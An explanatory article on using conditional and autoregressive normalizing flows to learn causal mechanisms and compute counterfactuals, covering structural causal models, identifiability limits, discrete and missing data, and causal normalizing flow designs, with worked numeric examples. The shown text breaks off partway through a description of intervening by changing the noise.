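# Learning causal mechanisms with conditional normalizing flows, and whether their counterfactuals can be trusted

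## Causal models, counterfactuals and normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns simple random noise into samples of some variable, such as a blood count or an image. In a *conditional* normalizing flow, the transformation also depends on other variables. Researchers in causal inference, the study of what interventions do, use conditional flows to model how a variable arises from its causes. The network takes the causes and some noise as input and outputs a value of the variable. Because the network is invertible, researchers can also run it backwards to recover the noise behind an observed value. They can then change one of the causes and run the network forwards with the same noise. The output estimates a *counterfactual*, the value that the variable would have had in that one case if the cause had been different.

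In *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) describe a patient with HIV who took zidovudine and had two kinds of immune cell counted in a blood test 20 weeks later. They ask whether the counts would have been different if the patient had also taken a second drug, didanosine. A randomised trial shows how the two treatments compare on average, but not what the combination would have done for this patient, who never took it. The same kind of question arises when people ask whether a decision was fair, who deserves blame for a harm, or which component caused a system to fail.

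### Structural causal models

Any causal conclusion needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference*, and there are several formal languages for stating them. Work on flows mostly uses the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An SCM describes a system with one equation per variable:

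xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the *parents* of xᵢ, the variables in the model that directly cause it. The *exogenous variable* uᵢ is unobserved noise that represents everything about the case that the parents do not explain. The function fᵢ is the *mechanism* that produces xᵢ. The model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. This distribution is the only source of randomness, so once the noise terms have values, the equations determine every other variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that in many applications the noise represents the individual unit, such as a patient, student or customer. Asking about "the same patient" under another treatment then means keeping the same values of u.

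The equals sign in these equations means assignment, from causes to effect, so rearranging an equation does not give a new mechanism. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child produces the model's *causal graph*. Most work on flows assumes that this graph has no loops, so the variables can be listed with every cause before its effects.

An SCM is *Markovian* if its exogenous variables are mutually independent, which rules out hidden common causes. The joint distribution of the observed variables then splits into one factor per mechanism:

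p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | pa₁) · p(x₂ | pa₂) · … · p(xₙ | paₙ)

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism and the noise distribution unchanged. In a randomised trial, the experimenter does something similar physically by assigning a drug at random, which replaces the usual process that determines which patients take it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

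Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first concerns what we can learn by observing, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second concerns the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will make my headache go away. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether my headache, which went away after I took an aspirin, would have gone away without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which the levels give opposite answers. A quarter of an invented population is naturally resistant to a disease. High blood pressure appears in 95% of resistant people and in nobody else. Physicians give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

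| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody took it |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would have lived with the drug? | About 2% |

The drug looks good in the records because the physicians gave it mainly to people whom it helps, but giving it to everyone would be disastrous. Only the third row shows that the physicians withheld the drug from almost nobody whom it would have saved. The drug would also have killed about 90% of the untreated patients who survived. No experiment could measure these last two figures directly, because we cannot observe how an untreated patient would have fared with the drug. We can compute them here only because the example comes with all its equations.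 The example is not Markovian, since resistance affects both blood pressure and survival.

With real data, nobody has the equations, and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, shows why this is a serious limitation. It states that, for variables with finitely many values, information at one level almost never determines the answers at a higher level. Here "almost never" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which Y copies X with no noise of its own, where experiments determine every counterfactual about the pair.

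Causal inference is still possible under the theorem because an analyst can combine data with assumptions about the SCM. If the model is Markovian and its graph is known, observational data are enough to answer questions at the second level, as long as the relevant combinations of parent values occur in the data. These assumptions are not enough, in general, to answer questions at the third level.

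### How to compute a counterfactual

Given a complete SCM, Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps.

1. *Abduction*: infer the exogenous variables of the case from what was observed.
2. *Action*: carry out the intervention, replacing the mechanism of the changed variable with a constant.
3. *Prediction*: run the modified equations forwards with the noise from the first step.

Abduction generally yields a probability distribution, since several settings of the noise may fit the same observation. In the drug example, treated patients survive only if they are resistant, so the 2% is the probability, given by abduction, that a patient who died untreated was resistant. But if each mechanism is invertible in its noise term, only one noise value fits. Abduction then reduces to running the mechanism backwards, as *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image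 Models* (2026) describes for medical images.

A small linear system shows the whole procedure. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, use a chain in which x₁ causes x₂ and x₂ causes x₃:

x₁ = u₁  
x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂  
x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃

Suppose we observe the case (1, 3, 10) and ask what x₃ would have been if x₂ had been 0. Abduction solves each equation for its noise, which gives u₁ = 1, u₂ = 3 − 2·1 = 1 and u₃ = 10 − 3·3 = 1. The action do(x₂ = 0) replaces the second equation with x₂ = 0. Prediction leaves x₁ at 1, because x₂ does not cause it, and gives x₃ = 3·0 + 1 = 1, so the counterfactual case is (1, 0, 1). Intervening on x₁ instead changes both later variables. Under do(x₁ = 0), the same noise gives x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 4.

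The chain also shows how the three levels differ. Let the noise terms be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Under do(x₂ = 0), x₃ averages 0 across the population, but it would be 1 in this particular case because of the case's own noise, which averages out across the population. Seeing and doing give different averages for x₁. Among cases that happen to have x₂ = 3, x₁ averages 1.2, since a high x₂ is evidence of a high x₁. Under do(x₂ = 3), x₁ still averages 0.

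### Normalizing flows

Everything in that calculation depended on knowing the coefficients 2 and 3, and on the equations being linear. A normalizing flow is a way of learning a much more flexible invertible equation from data. It starts from a *base distribution* that is easy to sample, usually a standard normal, and passes each draw u through a transformation T to produce x = T(u). The transformation must be invertible, and both it and its inverse must be differentiable, so u needs as many dimensions as x. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, take these conditions as the defining property of a flow. They make the density of x exactly computable through the *change-of-variables formula*:

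p(x) = q(u) / |det J(u)|, where u = T⁻¹(x)

Here q is the density of the base distribution and J(u) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of T at u. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T scales the volume of a small region around u. T preserves the probability inside the region, so doubling its volume halves the density there, and shrinking it raises the density. In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of T.

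A flow usually consists of several simple transformations applied in sequence. Inverting the flow means inverting each transformation in reverse order, and the logarithms of their determinants add up. The word "flow" refers to the path that samples follow through this sequence. "Normalizing" refers to the backward direction, which turns data into noise from the base distribution, typically a normal distribution. Computing the determinant for an arbitrary transformation of D variables takes time proportional to D³, so most practical designs restrict T to make that time proportional to D.

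Training is by *maximum likelihood*: an optimiser adjusts the parameters of T until the observed data have the highest possible average log-density,

(1/N) · Σₙ [ log q(uₙ) − log |det J(uₙ)| ], where uₙ = T⁻¹(xₙ)

With enough data this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the data distribution to that of the model. Papamakarios and colleagues show that this is equivalent to making the distribution of the recovered noise match the base distribution. They also show that flows can, in principle, represent any distribution that satisfies mild smoothness conditions and has positive density everywhere. A poor fit is therefore due to practical problems, either limited data or imperfect optimisation, rather than a limit of the approach.

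### Conditioning on the parents

A conditional flow takes a second input. In the definition of *Revisiting Unbiased Implicit Variational Inference* (2025), it is a differentiable map of two arguments that is a normalizing flow in the first argument for every value of the second. For causal modelling, the first argument is the exogenous variable and the second is the set of parents, which gives

x = T(u; pa)

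A conditional flow has the same form as a mechanism in an SCM. Usually an ordinary neural network takes the parents as input and outputs the parameters of the flow's transformation T. This network does not have to be invertible, because the parents are already in the data and don't need to be recovered from x. The base distribution is the same for every value of the parents, which fits the Markovian assumption that a variable's noise is independent of its parents. Training maximises the average of log p(x | pa) over the observed pairs (x, pa).

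The simplest useful case has one dimension and an *affine* transformation, one that only shifts and scales:

x = μ(pa) + σ(pa) · u, with u standard normal and σ(pa) > 0

The inverse is u = (x − μ(pa)) / σ(pa), and the slope of T is σ(pa). The change-of-variables formula then gives

p(x | pa) = 1 / (σ(pa) · √(2π)) · exp( −(x − μ(pa))² / (2σ(pa)²) )

which is a normal density whose mean and standard deviation vary with the parents. Its logarithm is −u²/2 − log σ(pa), plus a constant. The first term rewards parameters that make the recovered noise small. On its own it would drive σ(pa) towards infinity, since dividing by a huge number makes any residual small. The second term, which comes from the determinant, charges for that stretching, and the two balance when σ(pa) matches the real spread of the data. If σ is the same for all parent values, fitting μ is ordinary least-squares regression.

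Composing the inverse at the observed parents with the forward map at the new parents pa′ gives a formula for the counterfactual:

x′ = μ(pa′) + σ(pa′) · (x − μ(pa)) / σ(pa)

For the third variable of the chain, μ = 3x₂ and σ = 1. The observed case has x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 10, so the recovered noise is (10 − 9)/1 = 1, and setting x₂ to 0 gives x₃ = 1, as before. In general, a case one standard deviation above the mean for its old parent values stays one standard deviation above the mean for its new ones, which is a simple instance of rank preservation.

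A single affine step is easy to interpret, but it always makes the distribution of x given its parents normal, whatever networks produce μ and σ. If the real distribution is skewed or has two peaks, the model needs a more flexible T, or several variables and several layers.

### What a perfect fit leaves open

Suppose that the flow is flexible, the data unlimited and the training flawless, so that p(x | pa) is exactly right for every value of the parents. Whether the counterfactuals are then right as well is a question of *identifiability*. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, give the standard definition, which goes back to Pearl. Take a class of SCMs and a query Q, such as "what would x₃ have been in this case under do(x₂ = 0)?" The query is identifiable from observational data within the class if, for every pair of models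 M₁ and M₂ in it,

M₁ and M₂ imply the same distribution of observed variables ⟹ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

The definition assumes that the distribution is known exactly, as if from an infinite sample, so more data cannot make an unidentifiable query identifiable. Identifiability also depends on the model class. A query may be identifiable among linear models but not in a larger class that includes nonlinear ones. The definition does not require the true system to belong to the class, and if the system lies outside it, every model in the class may agree on a wrong answer.

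Without further restrictions, counterfactuals fail this test, because the likelihood measures only whether T maps the base distribution to the right distribution of outcomes for each value of the parents. A counterfactual relates noise values at one setting of the parents to noise values at another, and the likelihood does not measure that relation. The data do not contain it either, because each case appears only once, with one set of parents and one outcome.

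*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states the problem as a theorem. Let T(u; pa) fit the data perfectly, and let G(u; pa) be any invertible relabelling of the noise that leaves the base distribution unchanged. Define a second model that relabels the noise first and then applies T:

T̃(u; pa) = T( G(u; pa); pa )

The relabelled noise has the same distribution as the original, so both models imply the same p(x | pa) and receive the same likelihood on any dataset. Computing a counterfactual with the second model means inverting T and then G at the old parent values, then applying G and then T at the new ones. If G is the same for all parent values, G and its inverse cancel and the answer does not change. If G varies with the parents, they generally do not cancel, and the second model gives a different counterfactual for the same case. Such relabellings exist for every continuous noise distribution,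 so no score that depends only on the fitted distributions, including held-out likelihood and calibration, can show which model is right. The paper explicitly applies this result to normalizing flows. An exact likelihood makes it possible to recover a noise value from an observation, but does not establish that this value represents the same physical disturbance after the cause changes.

Experiments do not remove the difficulty. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that even when every interventional distribution is known exactly, the best possible method has a worst-case error above some positive amount. Average effects avoid this problem because an average effect is the difference between two means, each of which depends on only one treatment. An individual effect depends on how outcomes pair up across treatments, that is, on which result under the second drug belongs to the patient who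 had a given result under the first.

How much this should worry a user depends partly on what the user wants to claim. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) describe earlier counterfactuals from deep generative models as promising, but hold that without identification they have no causal interpretation beyond statistical prediction. The usual remedy is to restrict the mechanisms to a class in which only one fits the data. Braun and colleagues observe that different classes then give different answers for the same patient, and that researchers usually do not check whether the class they assumed is correct.

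## One conditional flow for each variable

An SCM has one mechanism per variable, and a conditional flow can represent one mechanism, so the most direct way to model a whole system is to fit a separate flow to each variable. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) developed this approach in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* and called the result a *deep structural causal model*. The user has to supply the causal graph, which the method neither learns nor checks, and assume that there are no hidden common causes. Each variable gets its own generative model, which takes the variable's parents as inputs. For single numbers, such as a person's age or brain volume, the model is a flow. For images, where flows need a lot of computation, Pawlowski and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which recovers the noise only approximately.

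Earlier deep causal models could simulate interventions but had no practical way to recover the noise of a particular case. One of them drew new noise for every variable downstream of the change, so it produced a random member of the population under the intervention (second level) instead of the counterfactual for that case (third level).

### Training and use

Because the density of a Markovian model splits into one factor per mechanism, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per variable. If the flows share no parameters, each term depends on only one of them, so each flow can train on its own. The procedure is:

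1. Read the parents of each variable off the graph.
2. Choose a flow for each variable, with an output range that suits it.
3. For every row of data, run the flow backwards at the observed parents to get uᵢ = Tᵢ⁻¹(xᵢ; paᵢ), and compute log p(xᵢ | paᵢ) with the change-of-variables formula.
4. Adjust the flow's parameters to raise the average, and keep the version that scores best on validation data.

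Pawlowski and colleagues also rescaled the inputs. They found that without rescaling, a network could learn mainly the dependence on the variable with the largest values.

To answer a counterfactual question about a case, the user applies Pearl's three steps to the fitted flows. Abduction, which infers the noise terms, is needed only for variables downstream of the change, because the change leaves all others as they were. The user can infer each noise term separately because it directly affects only its own variable, so the rest of the case adds no information about it once that variable and its parents are known. For prediction, the user goes through the downstream variables in causal order and computes x′ᵢ = Tᵢ(uᵢ; pa′ᵢ), where pa′ᵢ includes any parent values that have already changed.

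During training, every flow receives the measured values of its variable's parents rather than other flows' outputs, so a badly fitted mechanism does not affect how the others are trained. During prediction, each flow passes its output to the next, so their errors combine. Javaloy and colleagues point out that this gets worse along long causal paths.

Abduction with a flow is exact only in the sense that running the flow forwards again with unchanged parents returns the observed value. The recovered number may not be the true noise. Pawlowski and colleagues raise this concern but do not analyse it.

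### What the building blocks can represent

A flow for a single number is usually a short sequence of rising functions. Three kinds are common.

An *affine* step shifts and stretches its input. A *spline* joins several rising curve segments, and with enough of them it can approximate any rising curve over a given interval. A *fixed output transform* has no parameters to learn and only keeps the result within the right range. An exponential makes the output positive, and a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), keeps it between two limits.

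Some combinations of these pieces are older statistical models. In the table, s is a spline that turns normally distributed noise into noise of any other shape. The last column describes what happens to cases that start with the same parents and undergo the same change.

| Flow | Formula | Effect of changing the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | x = μ(pa) + s(u) | Every case moves by the same amount |
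| Location-scale | x = μ(pa) + σ(pa) · s(u) | Cases also move closer together or further apart |
| Additive noise, then exponential | x = exp(μ(pa) + s(u)) | Every case changes by the same percentage |
| Additive noise, then sigmoid | x = sigmoid(μ(pa) + s(u)) | Cases near the limits have little room to move towards them |
| Conditional spline | x = s(u; pa) | Each percentile can move by a different amount |

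The choice of output transform affects the counterfactuals. If a treatment raises the typical value from 10 to 20, an additive model predicts that an untreated patient at 30 would have reached 40 with treatment, while the exponential version predicts 60. With enough data, the likelihood can distinguish the two models because they imply different spreads among treated patients.

A location-scale model can shift and stretch a distribution but cannot change its shape. If a drug helps half of the patients a great deal and does nothing for the others, outcomes might have one peak without the drug and two with it. A conditional spline can represent this change. Pawlowski and colleagues used splines only for variables without parents, such as age, and for an intensity model that ignored its parent. All their flows that took parents as input were affine, followed by a fixed transform. For brain volume,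 this transform was an exponential, so the modeled volume is log-normal at each combination of age and sex.

A sigmoid has another drawback when its limits come from the data. Pawlowski and colleagues set them to the smallest and largest values in the dataset, so the model can't assign a noise value to a new case outside that range or produce a counterfactual outside it.

Javaloy and colleagues compared affine and spline layers on two simulated systems, using a single flow for all the variables. The spline layer fit better and estimated average effects and counterfactuals more accurately. In one system, every mechanism simply adds normal noise, which an affine layer can match exactly, so the spline's advantage there presumably came from easier training rather than extra flexibility.

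### Stroke thickness and brightness

Pawlowski and colleagues tested their method on images whose SCM they had designed themselves. They altered the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image collection, so that thicker strokes are brighter. The thickness t is 0.5 plus a draw from a gamma distribution, and averages 2.5. The intensity i is the median brightness of the pixels in the digit, on a scale from 0 to 255:

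i = 191 · sigmoid(0.5u + 2t − 5) + 64, with u standard normal

For a digit with t = 2 and u = 0, the sigmoid's input is −1 and its output is about 0.27, so the intensity is about 115. Under do(t = 3), the input becomes 1 and the output about 0.73, so the intensity rises to about 204.

A brighter digit of the same thickness has an intensity of 136. Abduction first undoes the scaling, which gives (136 − 64)/191, or about 0.38. The sigmoid gives that output when its input is about −0.5, so 0.5u + 4 − 5 = −0.5 and u = 1. With t = 3 and the same noise, the input is 1.5 and the intensity is about 220. This digit gains 84 units, compared with 88 for the first, because its intensity is closer to the upper limit of 255.

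The fitted intensity flow applied an affine step whose parameters depended on thickness, then a sigmoid, then a rescaling to the range of the data. The true mechanism has almost the same form, so the test was favourable to the flow. The main difference is that the flow used the logarithm of thickness, while the true formula uses thickness itself. A logarithmic curve can stay close to the line 2t − 5 at common thicknesses, but it falls below it for very thin and very thick strokes.

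The thickness flow reached an average log-density of −0.93, the same as the true gamma distribution. The intensity flow reached −4.30, compared with about −4.20 for the true mechanism, so it assigned the observed intensities roughly 10% less density on average. The predicted distributions after adding 1 to every thickness, or subtracting 0.5, also closely resembled the true ones.

Pawlowski and colleagues removed arrows from the causal graph to see how much it contributed. The pixel error in the table is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true counterfactual images after adding 2 to the thickness.

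| Model | Arrows in the graph | Average log p(i \| t) | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | −5.19 | 41.6 |
| Conditional | Thickness and intensity affect the image | −5.19 | 31.8 |
| Full | The same, and thickness affects intensity | −4.30 | 17.6 |

The independent model leaves the image unchanged. The conditional model thickens the stroke but does not brighten it. Adding the arrow from thickness to intensity cuts the pixel error by almost half. It also raises the density of the observed intensities by a factor of about 2.4, so we can detect a missing arrow of this kind from the likelihood.

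The error of 17.6 is harder to interpret because it combines the errors of the intensity flow and the image model, and the paper gives no separate figure for counterfactual intensities. The intervention is also extreme, since it changes an average digit's thickness from 2.5 to 4.5. Only about one digit in 200 is that thick, so the test largely measures how well the models extrapolate.

### Discrete variables

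Many variables are counts, categories or yes-or-no answers, but a flow produces continuous values. Fitting a flow directly to whole numbers fails because the flow can raise the likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes of density at those numbers. The usual remedy is *dequantisation*, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each value before fitting the flow, then rounds the flow's output down.

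Javaloy and colleagues justify this by treating the discrete variable as the whole-number part of a hidden continuous variable, which an ordinary invertible mechanism produces. Rounding the hidden variable down recovers the distribution of the discrete variable, but they note that the hidden variable cannot be recovered.

That is a problem for counterfactuals, because abduction requires the hidden value. Suppose that 40% of patients recover without a drug and 70% recover with it. In a perfectly fitted rising flow, the untreated patients who do not recover are those with the lowest 60% of noise values. With the drug, only the lowest 30% fail to recover. The random number added to the outcome determines where in the bottom 60% the model places an untreated patient who did not recover. For the same patient, the model predicts no recovery with the drug half of the time, when the noise value falls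 in the bottom 30%, and recovery the other half.

A user can repeat the calculation with many random numbers and report the 50% as a probability. But this figure also depends on the assumption that the mechanism's output rises with its noise, which here implies that the drug never prevents a recovery. Without that assumption, the same two recovery rates are compatible with any probability from 50% to 100%.

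Categories without a natural order cause another difficulty, because the user has to number them and the counterfactuals can depend on the numbering. Suppose 50% of a city's commuters drive, 30% take the bus and 20% cycle, and a higher fuel price would change these shares to 20%, 30% and 50%. If the numbering is car, bus, bicycle, a dequantised flow gives a 60% chance that a particular driver would have taken the bus at the higher price, and no chance that they would have cycled. If it is car, bicycle, bus, these two probabilities are swapped, although both versions fit the shares perfectly.

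Pawlowski and colleagues propose a different mechanism for categories, called *Gumbel-max*. It gives each category a score that depends on the parents, adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score, and picks the category with the highest total. The numbering of the categories no longer matters. The mechanism is also *stable*: if a change raises only the odds of the observed category, the case stays in that category. For the driver, it gives a 40% chance of still driving, 14% of taking the bus and 46% of cycling. Abduction again yields a distribution, since many noise values are consistent with the observed choice. For yes-or-no outcomes, Gumbel-max agrees with the rising flow and gives 50% in the drug example. With three or more categories, we cannot tell from the data on shares whether its answer is right.

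The effect of the added noise shrinks as the number of levels grows. Pixel brightness is also a whole number, but with 256 levels a shift of less than one level hardly matters. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) avoid adding noise to pixels. They train on the probability of each whole-number value and compute the noise only when they need a counterfactual.

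### Missing values

The method of Pawlowski and colleagues requires a value for every variable in every row, and medical records are rarely that complete. Discarding incomplete rows wastes data, and it can distort the results if some kinds of patient have more gaps than others. If the gaps are first filled with estimates, the flow treats those estimates as real measurements.

Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood*, train on the values that each row does contain. Their network handles all variables together, but each variable's transformation receives only its own parents, so it amounts to one conditional flow per variable. Take a chain in which x₁ causes x₂ and x₂ causes x₃, and a row in which x₂ is missing. The likelihood of the remaining values is

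p(x₁, x₃) = p(x₁) · ∫ p(x₃ | x₂) p(x₂ | x₁) dx₂

The integral averages over all the values x₂ might have had. To estimate it, the algorithm draws many noise values for x₂ and runs each one forwards through the flow at the observed x₁. It then evaluates p(x₃ | x₂) for each result and takes the mean. If x₃ is missing instead, its factor integrates to 1 and drops out. Only missing variables with an observed descendant need sampling. Hoang and colleagues used 512 draws, although accuracy stopped improving at 128 in one test.

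Besides a correct graph and no hidden common causes, the method needs two conditions to recover the full distribution:

- The values must be *missing at random*, which means that the chance of a gap depends only on values that the row does contain. A blood test that doctors order more often for older patients satisfies this if age is always on record. A question about income that rich people tend to skip usually does not.
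- Each variable must appear together with all its parents in some of the rows, across the whole range of their values. Hoang and colleagues call this *causal-family positivity*.

No row has to be complete. In the chain, some rows can contain only x₁ and x₂ and others only x₂ and x₃, because every mechanism then still has data. When Hoang and colleagues tested this on a nonlinear chain, the fit was about as good as when a similar amount of data was missing but some rows were complete. On a nonlinear system with four variables, the fit was clearly worse without complete rows, with a divergence of 0.13 from the true distribution, compared with 0.027 when some rows were complete. When they removed one of the two kinds of row for half the range of the shared variable, the errors appeared in that half.

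The main experiments used eight simulated systems, four linear and four nonlinear, with 30%, 60% or 90% of the values missing in every variable that has parents. The table shows the divergence from the true distribution (lower is better) for two systems in which x₁ causes x₂ and both cause x₃, with 60% missing at random. MICE is a popular method that fills each gap using regressions on the other variables. These experiments used linear regressions.

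| Training method | Linear system | Nonlinear system |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data, for reference | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Hoang and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| MICE, then a flow | 0.009 | 19.9 |
| Discarding incomplete rows | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The other systems followed a similar pattern. On the nonlinear ones, the new method had the lowest divergence in 23 of 24 settings and the lowest counterfactual error in 20. On the linear ones, MICE, a linear method for filling in missing values, had the lowest divergence in 23 of 24. Such a method works very well when the system is linear but can fail badly when it is not.

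In further tests, the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, which violates the first condition. The new method still had the lowest divergence on every nonlinear system, but its fit was worse than when values were missing at random. On the nonlinear chain with 60% missing, its divergence was 0.121, up from 0.025.

All eight systems add normal noise to a function of the parents, which the affine flows in these experiments can represent exactly. The results therefore show how the method performs with missing values when the flow is otherwise the right model. Hoang and colleagues also left gaps only in the training and validation data, and computed counterfactuals for complete cases. If a patient's record is missing a variable, the noise is unknown for that variable and for any variable it directly causes. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest sampling plausible values for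 the missing variable, which would give a range of possible counterfactuals instead of one.

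## One autoregressive flow for a whole causal system

Fitting a separate flow to each variable lets the flows' errors combine along causal paths and makes the number of parameters grow with the number of variables. In *VACA*, Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera (2021) gave the first problem as a reason to train one network on the whole system, and Javaloy and colleagues gave both.

An autoregressive flow is a natural choice for that network. It handles the variables in a fixed order, and each variable depends on its own noise and on the variables before it:

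xᵢ = τᵢ(uᵢ; x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The function τᵢ is invertible in uᵢ. If the order puts causes before effects, this equation has the form of a mechanism in an SCM, with all the earlier variables as possible parents. The likelihood also takes little computation. No variable depends on the noise of a later one, so the Jacobian is triangular and its determinant is the product of the derivatives ∂τᵢ/∂uᵢ.

### Causal autoregressive flows

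*Causal Autoregressive Flows* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) turned this similarity into a method called CAREFL, which restricts the flow in two ways. Every layer must keep the same order of variables, whereas ordinary flows shuffle the order between layers so that all variables can interact. Every layer must also be affine, with a shift and scale that depend on the earlier variables. A stack of affine layers in the same order is itself affine, so adding layers does not allow new shapes for the distribution of a variable given the earlier ones.

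Khemakhem and colleagues restricted their flow to be affine because they also wanted to learn the causal direction from data. A fully flexible flow can fit two variables equally well in either order, so its likelihood can't be used to tell which one is the cause. An affine flow usually fits better in the true direction. They prove that the direction is identifiable for two variables if the noise is normal and the function linking cause to effect is nonlinear and invertible. In practice, they fit one flow in each direction and choose the one with the higher likelihood on held-out data. On 108 real pairs of variables with known directions, this was right 73% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for three other methods. That error rate is a good reason to take the order from subject knowledge when possible. The affine restriction is unnecessary when the order is known, and Javaloy and colleagues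 drop it.

A wrong variable order can make a flow's counterfactuals wrong without affecting its fit. Take the first two variables of the earlier chain, x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂, with standard normal noise. This system is linear, so the theorem does not cover it, and a flow with x₂ first fits perfectly. It models x₁ as 0.4x₂ plus noise. For the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the recovered noise is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so under do(x₂ = 0) the flow changes x₁ to −0.2. In the true system, x₁ stays at 1 because x₂ does not cause it. *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026) describes the same bias in flows that place a treatment before a variable it does not affect.

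### Knowing the order or knowing the graph

A causal order contains less information than a graph. In the chain, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ rules out an effect of x₃ on x₁, but only the graph also rules out a direct effect of x₁ on x₃. As Sanchez-Martin and colleagues point out, a missing arrow is also a causal assumption, and CAREFL cannot make full use of it.

A flow given only the causal order has to learn from the data which earlier variables are irrelevant. With unlimited data and perfect training it would succeed, but in practice some false dependencies remain.

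*Masking* removes them in advance. One network takes all the variables as input and computes the parameters of every τᵢ. A mask fixes some of the network's weights at zero so that the parameters of τᵢ can depend only on the variables before the i-th in the order, or only on the i-th variable's parents if the mask is based on the graph.

Users often know only some of the arrows in a causal graph. In that case, Javaloy and colleagues merge variables whose relations are unknown into a block and order them arbitrarily within it. If any variable in one block affects any variable in another, they let every variable in the first block influence every variable in the second. The resulting flow supports interventions on whole blocks, but not on single variables within them. They applied this method to the German Credit data, grouping seven features into four blocks.

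### From noise to data, or from data to noise

The same SCM can be written in two directions. For the chain x₁ = u₁, x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂, x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃, they are:

| Noise to data | Data to noise |
|---|---|
| x₁ = u₁ | u₁ = x₁ |
| x₂ = 2u₁ + u₂ | u₂ = x₂ − 2x₁ |
| x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃ | u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂ |

A flow's layers can follow either column. Javaloy and colleagues call the first design *generative* and the second *abductive*. Both are invertible, so either can map noise to data and data to noise, but they differ in how well they follow the graph.

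In a noise-to-data flow with a graph mask, each layer computes a variable's new value from its old value and those of its parents. One layer therefore carries influence across only one arrow. In the chain, u₁ reaches x₂ after one layer and x₃ after two, so a single layer could not represent the effect of u₁ on x₃. In general, the flow needs at least as many layers as the longest causal path has arrows.

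If the mask enforces only the order, a single layer can learn the equation x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃ directly. Javaloy and colleagues call this a *shortcut*, because u₁ affects x₃ without going through x₂. The distribution is correct, but x₂ no longer appears in the equation for x₃. In the case (1, 3, 10), overwriting x₂ with 0 would leave x₃ at 10, although the right answer is 1. A shortcut can also arise under a graph mask if x₁ affects x₃ both directly and through x₂. A single layer represents the whole effect as direct, and two layers are needed to represent the two paths separately.

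Even with enough layers, this design guarantees the right dependencies only from noise to data. Suppose a small training error makes the flow learn 5.7u₁ instead of 6u₁ in the last equation. Solving for the noise then gives u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂ + 0.3x₁, so abduction for x₃ depends on x₁, which is not a parent of x₃.

A data-to-noise flow with a single layer and a graph mask avoids both problems. It computes

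uᵢ = τᵢ⁻¹(xᵢ; paᵢ)

so u₃ depends only on x₃ and x₂, whatever the weights are. To generate data, the user inverts the layer one variable at a time: x₁ from u₁, then x₂ from u₂ and x₁, then x₃ from u₃ and x₂. The noise u₁ can reach x₃ only by first changing x₂. The dependencies are therefore right in both directions by construction. A second layer would break the guarantee, since the first layer could mix x₁ into the second component and the next layer could pass it on to the third.

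Javaloy and colleagues recommend this design, and their term *causal normalizing flow* usually refers to it. Hoang and colleagues still used it in 2026 in work on missing values. It is also fast to train, because one pass through the network gives all the noise terms and hence the likelihood. Generating a case is slower, because it takes one step per variable. A noise-to-data flow generates quickly but needs a step per variable to evaluate the likelihood.

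*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes another way to build the causal graph into a flow. The flow has as many layers as variables, and each layer acts on only some of the variables.

The recommended design resembles a set of separate flows more than the phrase "one network" suggests, because its likelihood has a separate term for each variable. The mechanisms share weights, which saves parameters, but the flow still generates variables one after another, so an error in x₂ affects x₃. Javaloy and colleagues compared their flow only with other single-network models, so their results don't show whether it is more accurate than separate flows.

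### Intervening by changing the noise

Replacing the equation for x₂ with a constant does not work in a flow with shortcuts, where later variables may not use the value of x₂ at all. To carry out do(x₂ = 0), Javaloy and colleagues instead leave the equations alone and choose the noise that makes x₂ equal 0. For the case (1, 3, 10), the procedure is:

1. Run the flow from data to noise, which gives u = (1, 1, 1).
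2. Replace x₂ with 0 in the data and run the flow to noise again, keeping only the new value of u₂. Here u₂ = 0 − 2·1 = −2.
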